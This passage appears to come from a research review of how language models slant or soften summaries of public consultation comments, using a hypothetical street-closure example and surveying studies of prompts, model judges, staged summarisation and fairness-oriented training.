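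Coverage of names fell below the baseline, which was already low, since the mid-sized models kept only about 8 to 10 per cent of the names in the articles. The loss was consistent, though an appendix to the paper describes the effects on coverage as small. The paper interprets the loss as trading one form of bias for another. One possible explanation is that the summaries had a maximum length, so sentences about the balance of opinion left less room for details, which in Eastmere might include the pharmacy that people in wheelchairs couldn't reach.

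The prompt with source labels gave the models the most information but reduced summary quality the most. Its instructions partly conflict, because they ask for a neutral tone where possible and also for the original sentiment of every article, which is hard to do when an article is angry. The summaries from this prompt shared the fewest words with the articles. The size of that loss is less certain than its direction, because the main word-overlap score fell by exactly 0.038 for seven models ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and such different models are unlikely to lose exactly the same amount.

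Labels could also distort summaries of public comments. Kim and colleagues found that the summary of an identical comment changed when only the commenter's job title was different. Labelling a comment "conservative" might likewise lead a model to summarise what conservatives usually say instead of what the commenter wrote.

The step-by-step prompt also needs editing before a council could use it. It includes an instruction to note alternative views that the text implies. That can add useful context to a news summary, but in a consultation it could lead the model to report an argument that nobody submitted.

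### Letting the largest model choose

Huang and colleagues also tried keeping the prompt unchanged and choosing among summaries from different models. Every model in a family summarised the same articles. The family's largest model then compared the summaries two at a time, in random order, and the summary that won the most comparisons became the final version.

The results were mixed across the three judge models. With Llama, the chosen summaries had a smaller equality gap and were about as good as before on everything else. With Qwen, almost nothing changed. With Gemma, the proportions improved but most other measures got worse, perhaps because the largest Gemma is much smaller than the other two judges and follows complicated instructions less well.

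The judge's instructions may also be part of the problem. They list equal and proportional representation as separate criteria, although the two conflict when the sources are uneven. Their only example of a bad summary calls a Democratic senator's bill "brilliant" and describes a Republican as opposing it "stubbornly", so a judge given this example might get better at spotting slant towards Democrats than slant towards Republicans. Even a good judge can only choose from the versions the family has written, so if they all leave out the same argument, the chosen summary will too.

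Mid-sized models generally had the best balance of scores, so choosing the largest model to write the summary isn't a reliable fix either. The largest Qwen model had the smallest equality gap and the most neutral tone in its family, but it was the worst at keeping the proportions of the sources.

### Asking the model to count first

An instruction to "be fair" leaves the model to work out what a fair share for each view would be. *REFER* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025) tries to make this explicit with a prompt that asks the model to determine how many of the inputs express each view and then write a summary that reflects those frequencies. The prompt doesn't supply the true figures, so the model has to do the counting itself. The idea comes from a finding in psychology that people often reason better about "30 out of 100" than about an abstract probability.

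They tested it on sets of 30 political tweets and sets of eight product reviews. A third of the sets were evenly split, and the rest were split 75–25 in one direction or the other. These texts are closer to public input than news articles are, because each is short and expresses somebody's opinion. The table gives one set of their results. The scores measure how far the split in the summary differs from the split in the source, so lower scores are fairer.

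| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 30.77 | 28.43 | 27.97 | 26.87 |
| "Be fair" | 30.67 | 29.70 | 28.60 | 27.57 |
| "You are an unbiased person" | 30.53 | 28.50 | 26.80 | 28.53 |
| Count first | 27.27 | 29.47 | 33.87 | 27.37 |
| Count first and "be fair" | 27.47 | 28.53 | 31.73 | 27.23 |

Telling a model to be fair barely changed its score, which got slightly worse for three of the four models. Asking for a count improved GPT-4o-mini's score by 3.5 points, and by more when the prompt also told the model to think step by step. It made little difference to GPT-4o or the larger Llama. It made the smaller Llama's score worse by nearly six points, and that model also did worse on the study's other three measures of fairness.

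Huang, Fayek and Zhang conclude that the method suits larger models that are better at following instructions. This is probably because a weak model miscounts and then writes a summary to match the wrong count. Even where the method helps, the gains are modest, since GPT-4o-mini's score of 27.27 is still far from zero.

A council may be able to avoid the counting problem if its form has a box for "support" or "oppose", because it can then put the known totals in the prompt. Otherwise it needs to label the comments, and any slant in the labels will carry over into the summary. Older studies supplied the true shares, but Huang, Fayek and Zhang wanted a method for the many cases where nobody knows them.

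### When the instructions themselves lean

A neutrality prompt may conflict with other instructions, such as a staff member's request for a summary in partisan terms. In *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Panchagnula, Coburn and colleagues (2026) had five small models summarise 100 recordings of speeches from the floor of the US Congress, and a larger model scored each summary for political neutrality from 1 to 5.

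The models averaged 4.24 with neutral instructions. The paper reports an average of 2.14 with slanted instructions, but the scores it lists for the five models average 1.72. As a correction, the researchers then also told the models to identify the policy, list the arguments for and against it, and set aside the requested slant. This brought the average back to about 4.16. Two models ended up slightly above their neutral scores, while Ministral reached only 3.20, compared with its neutral score of 3.85.

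So a structured instruction can undo most of the effect of a slanted one, at least as rated by a model judge. This helps protect against a careless or partisan user. But the baseline is what the model writes when nobody asks for slant, so returning to it doesn't remove the slant that comes from training.

Instructions that sound like a call for honesty can also add slant. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) examined a feature on the social network X that uses Grok to explain posts. They ran its published prompt on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion. Grok's claims supported the post's position 35 per cent of the time for pro-choice posts and more than half the time for pro-life posts.

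The researchers removed the four guidelines in X's prompt one at a time. Most of the difference came from a guideline that asks for "truthful and based insights" and for challenges to mainstream narratives. ("Based" is online slang for bluntly unfashionable.) Without it, the remaining bias was no longer statistically significant. Another guideline, which limits the answer to context and backstory, made more of the claims neutral. An official who tells a model to "see past the usual activists" could unintentionally have much the same effect as the "based" guideline.

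### Do newer models follow such instructions better?

Many of the models in these studies are old and small, and current ones may do much better. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reran a *Washington Post* test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Both models now have successors. The *Post* had reported that GPT-5.5 gave only the left-leaning argument in 80 per cent of its answers. The *Post* had told the models to write at most 30 words, in simple language, and not to give "the essay" a title.

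GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers fell to 62 per cent without the word limit and to 34 per cent with none of these instructions. When the author also dropped questions on which the two parties don't really divide, it fell to 15.8 per cent, and Claude's share was zero. The author considers both models much more even-handed than those of 2024. They gave both sides here without a neutrality prompt, so such an instruction might have less slant to remove.

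But the same experiment shows that an apparently harmless instruction can easily make answers one-sided again. The word limit matters most for consultations, because briefs are meant to be short. An aide who asks for "two sentences on the street closure" may undo a neutrality prompt given elsewhere in the instructions. An answer can also mention both sides and still favour one. When the answers about live disputes were scored more strictly, 72.6 per cent of GPT-5.5's still showed some preference for the left, compared with 29.5 per cent of Claude's.

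The evidence is less encouraging when a model works with someone else's text. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine models to draft or improve social media posts on contested topics, and told them to preserve the voice and meaning of the original. The models still shifted the opinions in a consistent direction on most topics, for example towards gun control and against atheism. Eight of the nine were open models, and the other was gpt-5.6-luna, a recent OpenAI model. The shifts correlated only loosely (0.41) with the models' own stated opinions, and on atheism they went in the opposite direction to those opinions. A model's stated views are therefore a poor guide to how it will change the opinions in a letter.

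Editing a post and summarising a thousand comments are different tasks, but both require a model to pass on views that aren't its own. The closest evidence on public input is from *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), which had a range of models summarise people's opinions on public questions. All of them represented minority opinions less well than the rest, and by similar amounts. The average shortfall was about 34 times what the researchers found for opinions picked at random. Switching from one of these models to another wouldn't have helped much, though the newest models might do better.

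The wording of the instruction also matters more when a model is better at following it. If a council wants to know how opinion divided but tells the model to "treat both sides equally", a strong model will follow the instruction and produce false balance, while a weak one may drift back towards the proportions in the file.

A better prompt for Eastmere would state that 700 people oppose the closure and 300 support it, and ask for a summary that gives each side space in that proportion. It would also tell the model to include every distinct argument, keep the strength of feeling in the letters, and add nothing that isn't in them, and it would allow enough length to do all this. None of these studies tried such a prompt on public comments with a current model, so the council would have to test it against a plain request before using it.

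## When does a neutral-sounding summary misreport what people said?

A summary can avoid loaded words and mention both sides but still mislead an official about the comments. This tends to happen in four ways, and a prompt asking for neutrality can encourage all of them. In Eastmere, 700 of the 1,000 comments oppose closing the main shopping street to cars. Suppose also that the council's published plan keeps the number 12 bus on the street, although five people fear losing it.

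| Problem | Wording that fits the comments | Neutral-sounding version |
|---|---|---|
| Equal room for unequal numbers | "Opponents outnumber supporters by more than two to one." | "Some residents oppose the closure, while others support it." |
| Equal standing for unequal evidence | "Five people fear losing the number 12 bus, which the plan keeps." | "Residents disagree about whether the number 12 bus would survive." |
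| Softened anger or opposition | "Many opponents are furious and want the council to drop the plan." | "Some residents have concerns and suggest improvements." |
| Vagueness | "Opponents want to park near the shops, and supporters want no cars there." | "Residents want a street that works for everyone." |

The sentences on the right are all calm, and none is flatly false, but an official who read only those would wrongly expect a quiet council meeting.

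### Where the idea of false balance comes from

A summary creates false balance when it gives two views equal space although more people hold one of them, or treats them as equally credible although one has stronger evidence. The idea comes from research on journalism, where reporters often try to be fair by giving both sides of a dispute about the same attention. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined how this affected coverage of global warming, using a random sample of 636 articles that four leading US newspapers published between 1988 and 2002.

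Of the 340 articles that discussed the causes of warming, 52.65 per cent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute and the view that natural fluctuations alone explain it. Another 35.29 per cent mentioned both views but emphasised the human contribution, which was closest to what climate scientists thought. Reporters could quote everyone accurately and still make a small group of sceptics look like half of climate scientists.

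Boykoff and Boykoff also found that 78.20 per cent of articles gave balanced accounts of what to do about warming, and they counted this as bias. That part of their argument is much weaker because, as Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008) points out, it confuses what the science shows with what people should do in response. Max Boykoff later separated the two questions. The 2004 paper even quotes the writer Ross Gelbspan, who thought that equal weight was a proper check on bias in political and social disputes and caused problems only in scientific ones.

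In a consultation summary, the space given to a view can be out of proportion to the evidence or to the number of people who hold it, and correcting one imbalance can worsen the other. If 300 people in Eastmere, rather than five, mistakenly believed that the bus would stop, a summary in proportion to the comments would record opinion accurately but mislead readers about the bus, unless it also mentioned what the plan says.

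The political effect of false balance depends on who is in the minority. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists biased writing techniques and whom each one favours, and classes false balance as favouring the minority or fringe view. So giving both sides equal room in a summary helps the left when most of the letters come from the right, and vice versa, whichever way the model leans.

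### What AI browsers do to angry news

The most extensive evidence on softening comes from news. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) audited the summary tools in three web browsers: Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. Each browser used its default function to summarise the same 13,777 political articles from 15 US outlets, five each from the left, centre and right, producing 41,331 summaries. The researchers added no neutrality prompt, so the results show what ordinary users get.

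On average, the article supported 82.8 per cent of the sentences in its summary and contradicted 2.5 per cent. The other 14.7 per cent contained something the article neither supported nor contradicted. Accuracy barely differed between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Outright inventions appeared in only about 1 per cent of sentences, but in nine of the 90 summaries the researchers checked by hand.

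The most common error was mixing up who said what. If one person said X and another said Y, the summary might attribute both statements to both people. In a consultation, such a summary could credit shopkeepers with an argument that only disabled residents had made.

Tone changed much more than facts did. The browsers toned down the anger in 56.1 per cent of angry articles (42 per cent for Comet, 53 for Chrome and 73 for Edge) and added anger to only 2.3 per cent of the others. They reduced fear in 21.2 per cent of fearful articles and added it to 11.7 per cent of the others, often by keeping a stark claim and dropping the context around it. These figures are approximate, because a language model rated the emotions and its anger ratings matched a human rater's in only 80 per cent of a small sample.

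The browsers also made many partisan articles more neutral, but they did so unevenly.

| Article's stance | Number of articles | Share with a more neutral summary (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable to Republicans | 835 | 41.2 |
| Hostile to Republicans | 4,203 | 22.6 |
| Favourable to Democrats | 752 | 34.9 |
| Hostile to Democrats | 2,136 | 33.3 |

Praise for Republicans disappeared almost twice as often as criticism of them. Xia and colleagues think the wording of the articles explains at least part of this gap, which looks like bias against Republicans. They read 20 of the articles alongside their summaries and found that praise mostly lay in the framing and the choice of quotations, which are easily lost in a summary, while criticism was more often the substance of the article. Articles hostile to Republicans also tended to focus on that criticism throughout, whereas criticism of Democrats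 was often a side theme in an article that favoured Republicans, so it was easier to drop.

Twenty articles are too few to show whether Edge is biased, but the researchers suspect it may be. Edge usually introduced its summaries as "clear, concise", but it replaced "concise" with "neutral" for 6.6 per cent of articles favourable to Republicans and 1.9 per cent of those favourable to Democrats.

In the paper's totals, about five articles were hostile to Republicans for every favourable one. The ratio stayed near five to one in the summaries from Chrome and Comet, because some other articles gained a favourable tone when summarised, but it rose to about seven to one in Edge's summaries.

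### Is softening a service or an error?

A calmer summary arguably helps news readers. They mostly want to know what happened, and the anger may be the outlet's way of holding their attention. Xia and colleagues note that partisan news increases polarisation and that negative news puts many people off politics. They also see a drawback, because tone can convey how urgent a story is and make a journalist's bias easier to spot.

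When residents respond angrily to a council consultation, their anger is part of the views the council asked for. Suppose a resident writes, "You promised in March to leave this street alone. This is a betrayal," and the summary turns this into "Some residents expressed disappointment with the process." The official who reads it doesn't learn about the broken promise or how strongly the resident feels. The summary can leave out insults, but it should report that people are angry, roughly how many, and why.

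Toning down angry comments can slant a summary even when the model treats both sides alike. If 180 opponents and 15 supporters wrote angrily, and the model tones down half of each group's comments, it understates the anger in 90 opposing comments but only seven or eight supporting ones. The side with more angry comments is often the one the proposal would hurt.

A council may get softened summaries even if it doesn't ask for neutrality, because the usual training seems to encourage them. Developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) reports that this suppressed sentiment by 30 to 40 per cent with one common method and 25 to 30 per cent with another. *Multilingual Sentiment Aware Text Summarization* (2026) calls the effect "sentiment drift", in which the facts mostly survive but the emotion weakens. It attributes this mainly to a penalty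 that keeps the model close to its earlier version during training. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* suggests the broader cause is that preference training rewards cautious writing.

Summaries can also tone down praise. In summaries of Amazon reviews, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that the most common change of framing was from positive to neutral. This happened in about 6 to 7 per cent of summaries by Llama models and GPT-3.5, and in 21 per cent of those by a small Microsoft model. All of these models are now old. If a plan's supporters are the enthusiastic ones, softening may therefore hurt them instead.

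Opposition can also weaken while emotional language stays or increases. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Extensive use of a model led to nearly 70 per cent more essays that stayed neutral on the question. But when three models revised 86 older student essays about self-driving cars, they roughly doubled the emotional language, both positive and negative.

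One student's essay concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. A model that was supposed to correct only the grammar turned this objection into a condition by writing that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently.

*DOCKET* (2026) found a similar tendency when gpt-5-mini wrote its own comments on 558 US rulemakings. Only 5.1 per cent of the claims in the model's comments opposed the rule, compared with 30.4 per cent in real comments, while 85.9 per cent asked for changes, compared with 43.8 per cent. The model wasn't summarising anyone, so these figures don't measure how often a summary would weaken an objection. They do suggest checking whether a summary turns "don't do this" into "do this differently", a change that a measure of anger alone would miss.

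### Sentences that nobody would sign

Few people would tell a council that they want "a street that works for everyone", but a summary may use such a sentence because people who disagree can all accept it. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), on work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, notes that diverse groups agree more easily on bland or abstract statements than on specific ones. Methods that look only for agreement may therefore favour bland statements. The scoring guide in *Agora* (2026), a project that teaches people to find consensus, gives "the wage should be fair" as an example of a statement that may be popular but should score low for quality.

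Vague attribution causes a related problem. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* lists phrases such as "critics say" and "many people believe" as favouring the opinion they introduce, because nobody is accountable for it. In a consultation, such phrases also leave out a figure that the council could easily give, since "many" might mean 40 people or 400.

One simple check is to show a sentence from the summary to someone from each side and ask whether it states their view. If both say yes, it doesn't report their disagreement. If both say no, it probably doesn't report anyone's view. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* used a more formal version of this check, in which 4,500 people wrote their own opinion on a public question and then rated a summary separately for how neutral it was and how well it represented that opinion. General-purpose language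 models were poor substitutes for these raters, since their scores never correlated with people's scores above 0.4, so the council would do better to ask residents to rate its summaries.

### Equal room or a head count?

People disagree about whether a summary is wrong to give each side equal space when their numbers differ. One view is that officials mainly need arguments. An objection doesn't become more persuasive when 400 people copy it, and a single letter may reveal a legal flaw that everyone else missed. The number of comments on each side may mostly show which side organised better.

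Readers also seem to accept answers that give each side equal space. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), people rated chatbot answers on contested issues. When an answer gave each side a paragraph instead of arguing for one, approval fell by less than 10 per cent on either side, and agreement that the answer was fair fell by at most 2 per cent. The study did not test summaries of comments.

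The other view is that officials also need to know how many people object and how strongly. A council that hears only that there are good arguments on both sides won't know that hundreds of people want it to drop the plan. One rule for choosing which opinions to display, in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026), is that each opinion on a short list should represent about the same number of participants. If Eastmere's list had ten places, each would represent about 100 people and seven would go to opponents. The paper notes that such a list may still repeat itself, so four of those seven could be about parking.

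Both views are reasonable, and a summary can serve both by separating the counts from the arguments. This requires recording each comment's position and argument separately. A form in *When Models Disagree* (2026), designed for labelling US public comments, has one field for support or opposition, another for the main argument and a third for an explanation of that argument. The first field allows only "support" or "oppose", so Eastmere would need to add a category for people who would accept the closure with changes, and a separate field for strength of feeling. In one version of *REFER*, Huang and colleagues also have a model compare the finished summary with the counts and list any discrepancies for another model to correct.

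Eastmere's summary might then begin like this:

> Of the 1,000 people who wrote, 700 oppose the closure and 300 support it. Among the opponents, 450 want the council to drop the plan and 250 would accept it with changes. About 180 opponents and 15 supporters wrote angrily. Most of the angry opponents believe that the council broke a promise it made in March. The main arguments against the closure are lost trade (310 people), traffic in the side streets (240) and access to the pharmacy for people who can't walk far (90). The main arguments for it are a safer walk to school (140), cleaner air (95) and less noise (70).

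The first paragraph is proportional, and the second gives each side three arguments. An official can check whether the pharmacy problem is real without caring that only 90 people mentioned it.

Giving the counts may not fully prevent false balance, however. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, showed about 400 Americans how a panel of economists had voted on an issue. Some of them also saw one comment from each side. On carbon taxes, for example, 93 per cent of the panel agreed with the statement and 2 per cent disagreed. On issues like this, people who saw the comments thought the economists agreed less, and were less inclined to think they agreed enough to guide policy, even though the exact figures were on the same screen. On issues that divided the economists, the comments made little difference.

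In similar experiments with film reviews, the effect was larger when people had to rate each excerpt, which suggests that focusing on individual comments draws attention away from the totals. The experiments didn't test officials reading consultations, and the votes that produced the effect were more lopsided than 70–30. Still, Eastmere should probably put the count next to each argument as well as at the top.

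Plainly stating the overall balance of views may also help. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes research in which a statement emphasising expert consensus reduced the weight readers gave to climate change deniers. Koehler suggests testing another remedy, showing comments in proportion to how common they are. This would again conflict with giving each side equal room, but only in the choice of quotations.

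### Different standards for facts and values

The bus and the closure itself call for different kinds of neutrality, because whether the plan keeps the bus is a question of fact, while whether drivers should give up the street is largely a question of values. An October 2026 proposal from the company Forum AI builds this distinction into editorial standards for chatbots. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, interviewed experts and turned their reasoning into a flowchart that classifies the user's request and then applies a standard for that type. Under the standard for purely factual questions, a chatbot fails if it treats weak evidence as equal to strong evidence. The table gives some of the other standards, with examples of what an Eastmere official might ask.

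| Type of request | What counts as neutral | Example from Eastmere |
|---|---|---|
| Question about what should happen | Balanced presentation without steering | "Should we close the street?" |
| Request to argue one side | Doing so, since refusing is a failure | "Write out the opponents' case." |
| Question with a false or insulting premise | Correcting the premise without overcorrecting | "Why do the usual complainers oppose this?" |
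| Open-ended question | Calling the matter nuanced only if it is | "What did residents think?" |

Two experts separately applied the standards to chatbot answers about news. They agreed fairly well on whether answers were neutral, with a score of 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed less on which way an answer leaned, with a score of 0.65, just below the paper's own threshold of 0.67. An automated judge scored 0.86 out of 1 at reproducing the experts' verdicts on neutrality. Goldfarb and colleagues argue that AI companies can't credibly grade their own products, and the same caution applies here because Forum AI was testing its own method.

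The standards need some adapting for public comments, because a summary has to report mistaken claims as well as correct ones. It should attribute the fear about the bus to the five people who expressed it, then state the fact separately.

Whoever checks the claims must apply the same test to both sides. A model that corrected the opponents' claim about buses but not the supporters' exaggeration of the gain in air quality would add slant while appearing careful. Goldfarb and colleagues also warn against attributing the two sides' claims differently.

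Many comments mix fact and value. "This will kill the town centre" includes a forecast about trade, which evidence can inform but not settle, and a judgement about what a town centre is for. Even Boykoff and Boykoff blurred the line between fact and value, so a language model will probably draw it in the wrong place sometimes. It would be safer for council staff to list the claims from both sides that they can check before the model writes anything.

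## Do step-by-step pipelines and retraining work better than instructions?

Besides adding a neutrality prompt, a council can split the job into steps, which changes how the comments reach the model, or use a model retrained to avoid slant. In the most detailed test of splitting the job, the steps helped speakers whom models had neglected because of when they spoke, after an instruction had failed to help them. A political gap remained with either method. Retraining has reduced slant in several experiments, but by much less on political tweets than on product reviews, and none of the experiments used public comments.

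### Summarising each comment on its own

The simplest way to summarise a consultation is to paste every comment into one long prompt, but models often overlook material in the middle of long prompts. Suppose that Eastmere's file lists comments by date, and that a drivers' group sent most of its letters halfway through the consultation. A model that overlooks the middle would under-report opposition to the street closure, even if it had no political lean. Shuffling the comments would spread the omissions across both sides, but the summary would still miss some comments.

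In staged summarisation, the model writes a short note on each comment separately, then merges the notes. Cunningham, Cross and Greene tested this in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, using five models to summarise 50 European Parliament debates (1,242 speeches) from 2005 and 2006.

They were looking mainly for inclusion bias, where summaries systematically leave out what some group of speakers said. (When the group is political, this is selection slant.) They distinguished it from hallucination bias, where summaries attribute things to a group that its members didn't say. Standard measures compare the summary with the whole debate, so a summary that swaps two speakers' positions can still score well. The researchers instead had a separate model extract each speaker's contribution from the summary, then scored it against the original speech on a scale from 0 to 1. Human experts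 judged 96 per cent of a sample of these extractions accurate.

The study compared four methods:

- **One prompt:** the model summarises the whole debate at once.
- **One prompt with an instruction:** the model must also "give equal attention to all speakers".
- **One level of staging:** the model writes a note on each speech, listing the issue, position, arguments, proposals and a few quotations, and then merges the notes.
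- **Two levels of staging:** the model summarises all the positions from the notes, then all the issues, all the arguments and all the proposals, and merges those four summaries.

The researchers fitted a curve to the scores for each model and method. These are the curves' values at three points in a debate, first with one prompt and then with two levels of staging.

| Model | Start of debate | Middle | End |
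|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 → 0.44 | 0.42 → 0.47 | 0.40 → 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 → 0.38 | 0.17 → 0.26 | 0.22 → 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 → 0.26 | 0.18 → 0.21 | 0.20 → 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.08 → 0.15 | 0.19 → 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 → 0.10 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 0.11 → 0.09 |

Scores for speakers in the middle rose with every model. They rose by about half with Sonnet 4 and nearly doubled with Phi-4, though Phi-4's score was very low to begin with. But some of the gain in fairness came from representing other speakers less well. With Haiku 4.5, the score for the first speakers fell by 0.09, while the score for those in the middle rose by only 0.03.

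One level of staging was less reliable than two. With Phi-4, it raised the score for the end of the debate from 0.19 to 0.55 but left the score for the middle at 0.08. This may be because the notes form a long prompt, so the model can neglect parts of them in the same way when it merges them. GPT-5, however, did slightly better with one level than with two.

The instruction to give everyone equal attention didn't significantly reduce the effect of speaking order in any model. With GPT-5, it lowered scores throughout the debate, and those in the middle fell from 0.42 to 0.28.

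Staging didn't remove the political slant either. The Claude models' summaries still included more of what left-of-centre parties had said than of what other parties had said. This was mostly inclusion bias, meaning that omission disadvantaged the other parties more than misquotation did. Phi-4 showed a similar gap only after staging, because with one prompt it had left out too many speakers from every party for a difference to show. Speakers of languages other than English also fared worse, even when the models worked from official English translations, and staging didn't clearly help.

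How much order matters probably depends on the length of the material. Huang and colleagues found no significant effect of order in their news summaries, but each set of articles had fewer than 5,000 words. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites evidence that order affects summaries of public deliberation. A thousand comments would usually be far longer than 5,000 words, so Eastmere should assume order matters until a test shows otherwise.

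### Training a model to sit between left and right

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the model is from doing what its developers want. To train against slant, developers need a loss that rises when the output is slanted.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Partisan Bias to Its Emotional Fingerprints*, did this for US news with a system called NeutraSum, based on BART, a small and now old language model. Each training example had one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning article on the same event, plus an expert-written summary. The main loss rewards the model for reproducing that summary, and NeutraSum adds two neutrality losses.

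Both neutrality losses use the model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content or style get similar lists. The equal-distance loss is |sim(*S*, *L*) − sim(*S*, *R*)|, where *S* is the summary, *L* and *R* are samples of left-leaning and right-leaning articles, and sim is similarity. If the similarities are 0.7 and 0.6, the loss is 0.1. The loss is zero whenever the two similarities are equal, even if the summary is equally unlike both samples. The contrastive loss therefore pulls *S* towards the expert's summary and pushes it away from the partisan articles. In the paper's formulas, however, *S* is the model's internal representation of the three input articles, so neither loss measures the finished summary.

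Liu and colleagues removed each neutrality loss in turn to see what it contributed. They measured emotive wording by having a model pick out the words that express an attitude, then adding up those words' dictionary scores for pleasantness (valence) and intensity (arousal). They also gave the models the Political Compass questionnaire, on which 0 is the centre of each axis.

| Version | Valence | Arousal | Economic axis | Social axis |
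|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both neutrality losses | 2.88 | 1.72 | −0.38 | 2.41 |
| No contrastive loss | 2.92 | 1.74 | 0.42 | 2.61 |
| No equal-distance loss | 3.08 | 1.77 | 0.38 | 2.51 |
| Expert's summaries | 2.34 | 1.48 | n/a | n/a |

The full version has the least emotive wording of the three, but the differences are small, and an earlier system had already reached a valence score of 2.89. The questionnaire results, which don't come from summaries, are weaker still. On the economic axis, removing the equal-distance loss moved the model from 0.38 left of centre to 0.38 right of it, which is no further from neutral. Changing the weights of the three losses moved the social score between −4.0 and 2.41 without a clear pattern. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) lists the language, phrasing and answer format of such a questionnaire among the sources of noise in its results.

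These scores can miss errors in a summary, as one of the paper's examples shows. The summary describes a court ruling that left a Texas abortion ban in force, and concludes that "opponents say it does not go far enough". The paper presents this as a neutral account of both sides. The wording is calm, but it almost certainly misreports the opponents' view, since people who oppose an abortion ban rarely complain that it is too weak.

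### Training a model to cover everyone fairly

Preference training shows a model two outputs at a time and makes it more likely to produce the better one. Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, used it to even out coverage. Their method, FairPO, works like this:

1. The model summarises a set of documents, such as 20 tweets labelled left, centre or right.
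2. An entailment model, which estimates whether one text supports another, scores how well the summary covers each document. The average for each group shows which group the summary covers best and which it covers worst.
3. The program removes a tenth of the documents, all from the best-covered group, and the model writes a new summary. The program then restores them and repeats the step with the worst-covered group.
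4. Of the three summaries, the one with the smallest gap in coverage becomes the preferred example and the one with the largest gap becomes the rejected example.
5. Training makes the preferred summary more likely and the rejected one less likely. An example gets more weight if it helps to correct a gap that has kept recurring in recent training.

Li and colleagues measured the gap within each summary and the gap that remains after averaging over all the summaries. The second is the better measure of slant. Both compare average coverage per document, so a larger group should get more room in total, which is close to proportional representation.

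The table compares FairPO with an instruction to reflect the mix of opinions in the documents. It shows the overall gap, averaged over three small models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. A lower gap is fairer.

| Material | No remedy | Instruction | FairPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | 2.40 | 1.57 | 0.44 |
| Tweets for or against a person or idea | 1.21 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Political tweets | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

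FairPO did far better than the instruction on product reviews but slightly worse on both sets of tweets, which are more like public comments than reviews are. FairPO had smaller gaps within individual summaries, but the reduction was smallest for political tweets, at 9 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for reviews.

The stronger argument for retraining is that it didn't damage the summaries. A model judge compared each remedy's summaries with the originals. With the instruction, Gemma's summaries lost on factual accuracy 51 percentage points more often than they won, and Llama's 24 points more often. FairPO caused no such loss. Human readers compared FairPO only with ordinary preference training, and only on product reviews. They found FairPO's summary fairer in 18 of 30 pairs and the other summary fairer in nine.

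Some evidence also comes from political opinion articles. In *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025) asked a small Llama model to summarise one side's case from several articles, and human readers counted the key points.

| Method | Included | Left out | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.34 | 3.06 | 0.77 |
| Write nine summaries, keep the best-scoring one | 1.54 | 2.88 | 0.74 |
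| Preference training on such choices | 1.72 | 2.50 | 0.62 |

Training worked best, but even the trained model left out more points than it included. Generating several summaries and choosing one gave part of the improvement without any training. Ri and colleagues also had the model criticise and revise its own work, which helped only slightly.

### A model inherits the errors of its scorer

All of this preference training relies on a program to decide which summary is better. Random mistakes by the program mostly weaken the training, but if its mistakes favour one side, the model learns to favour that side too.

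Suppose a summary covers both sides in Eastmere equally well, but the scorer misses a fifth of the matches for opponents because many of them write sarcastically. It scores the supporters' coverage at 0.50 and the opponents' at 0.40. Training then rewards summaries that cover the opponents more fully, until their true coverage reaches 0.625 and both sides score 0.50. By then, training has slanted the summaries towards the opponents, but the scorer detects no slant.

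Political scorers do have such errors. In *PoliticsBench*, three judge models gave a deliberately balanced answer an average score of 15.5, on the liberal side of zero. Training a model to score 0 with those judges would push it to the right of the balanced answer. The scorers in Ri and colleagues' study were imperfect too. In a test on summaries with known key points, their coverage scorer chose the better of two summaries 74 per cent of the time.

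A model can also learn slant from the texts it trains on. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on articles written from progressive or conservative viewpoints. Its score for even-handedness on Anthropic's paired requests fell from 82.0 to 49.8 per cent. When the researchers labelled every training article with its viewpoint and then asked the trained model for "unbiased" answers, the score fell only to 64.8 per cent.

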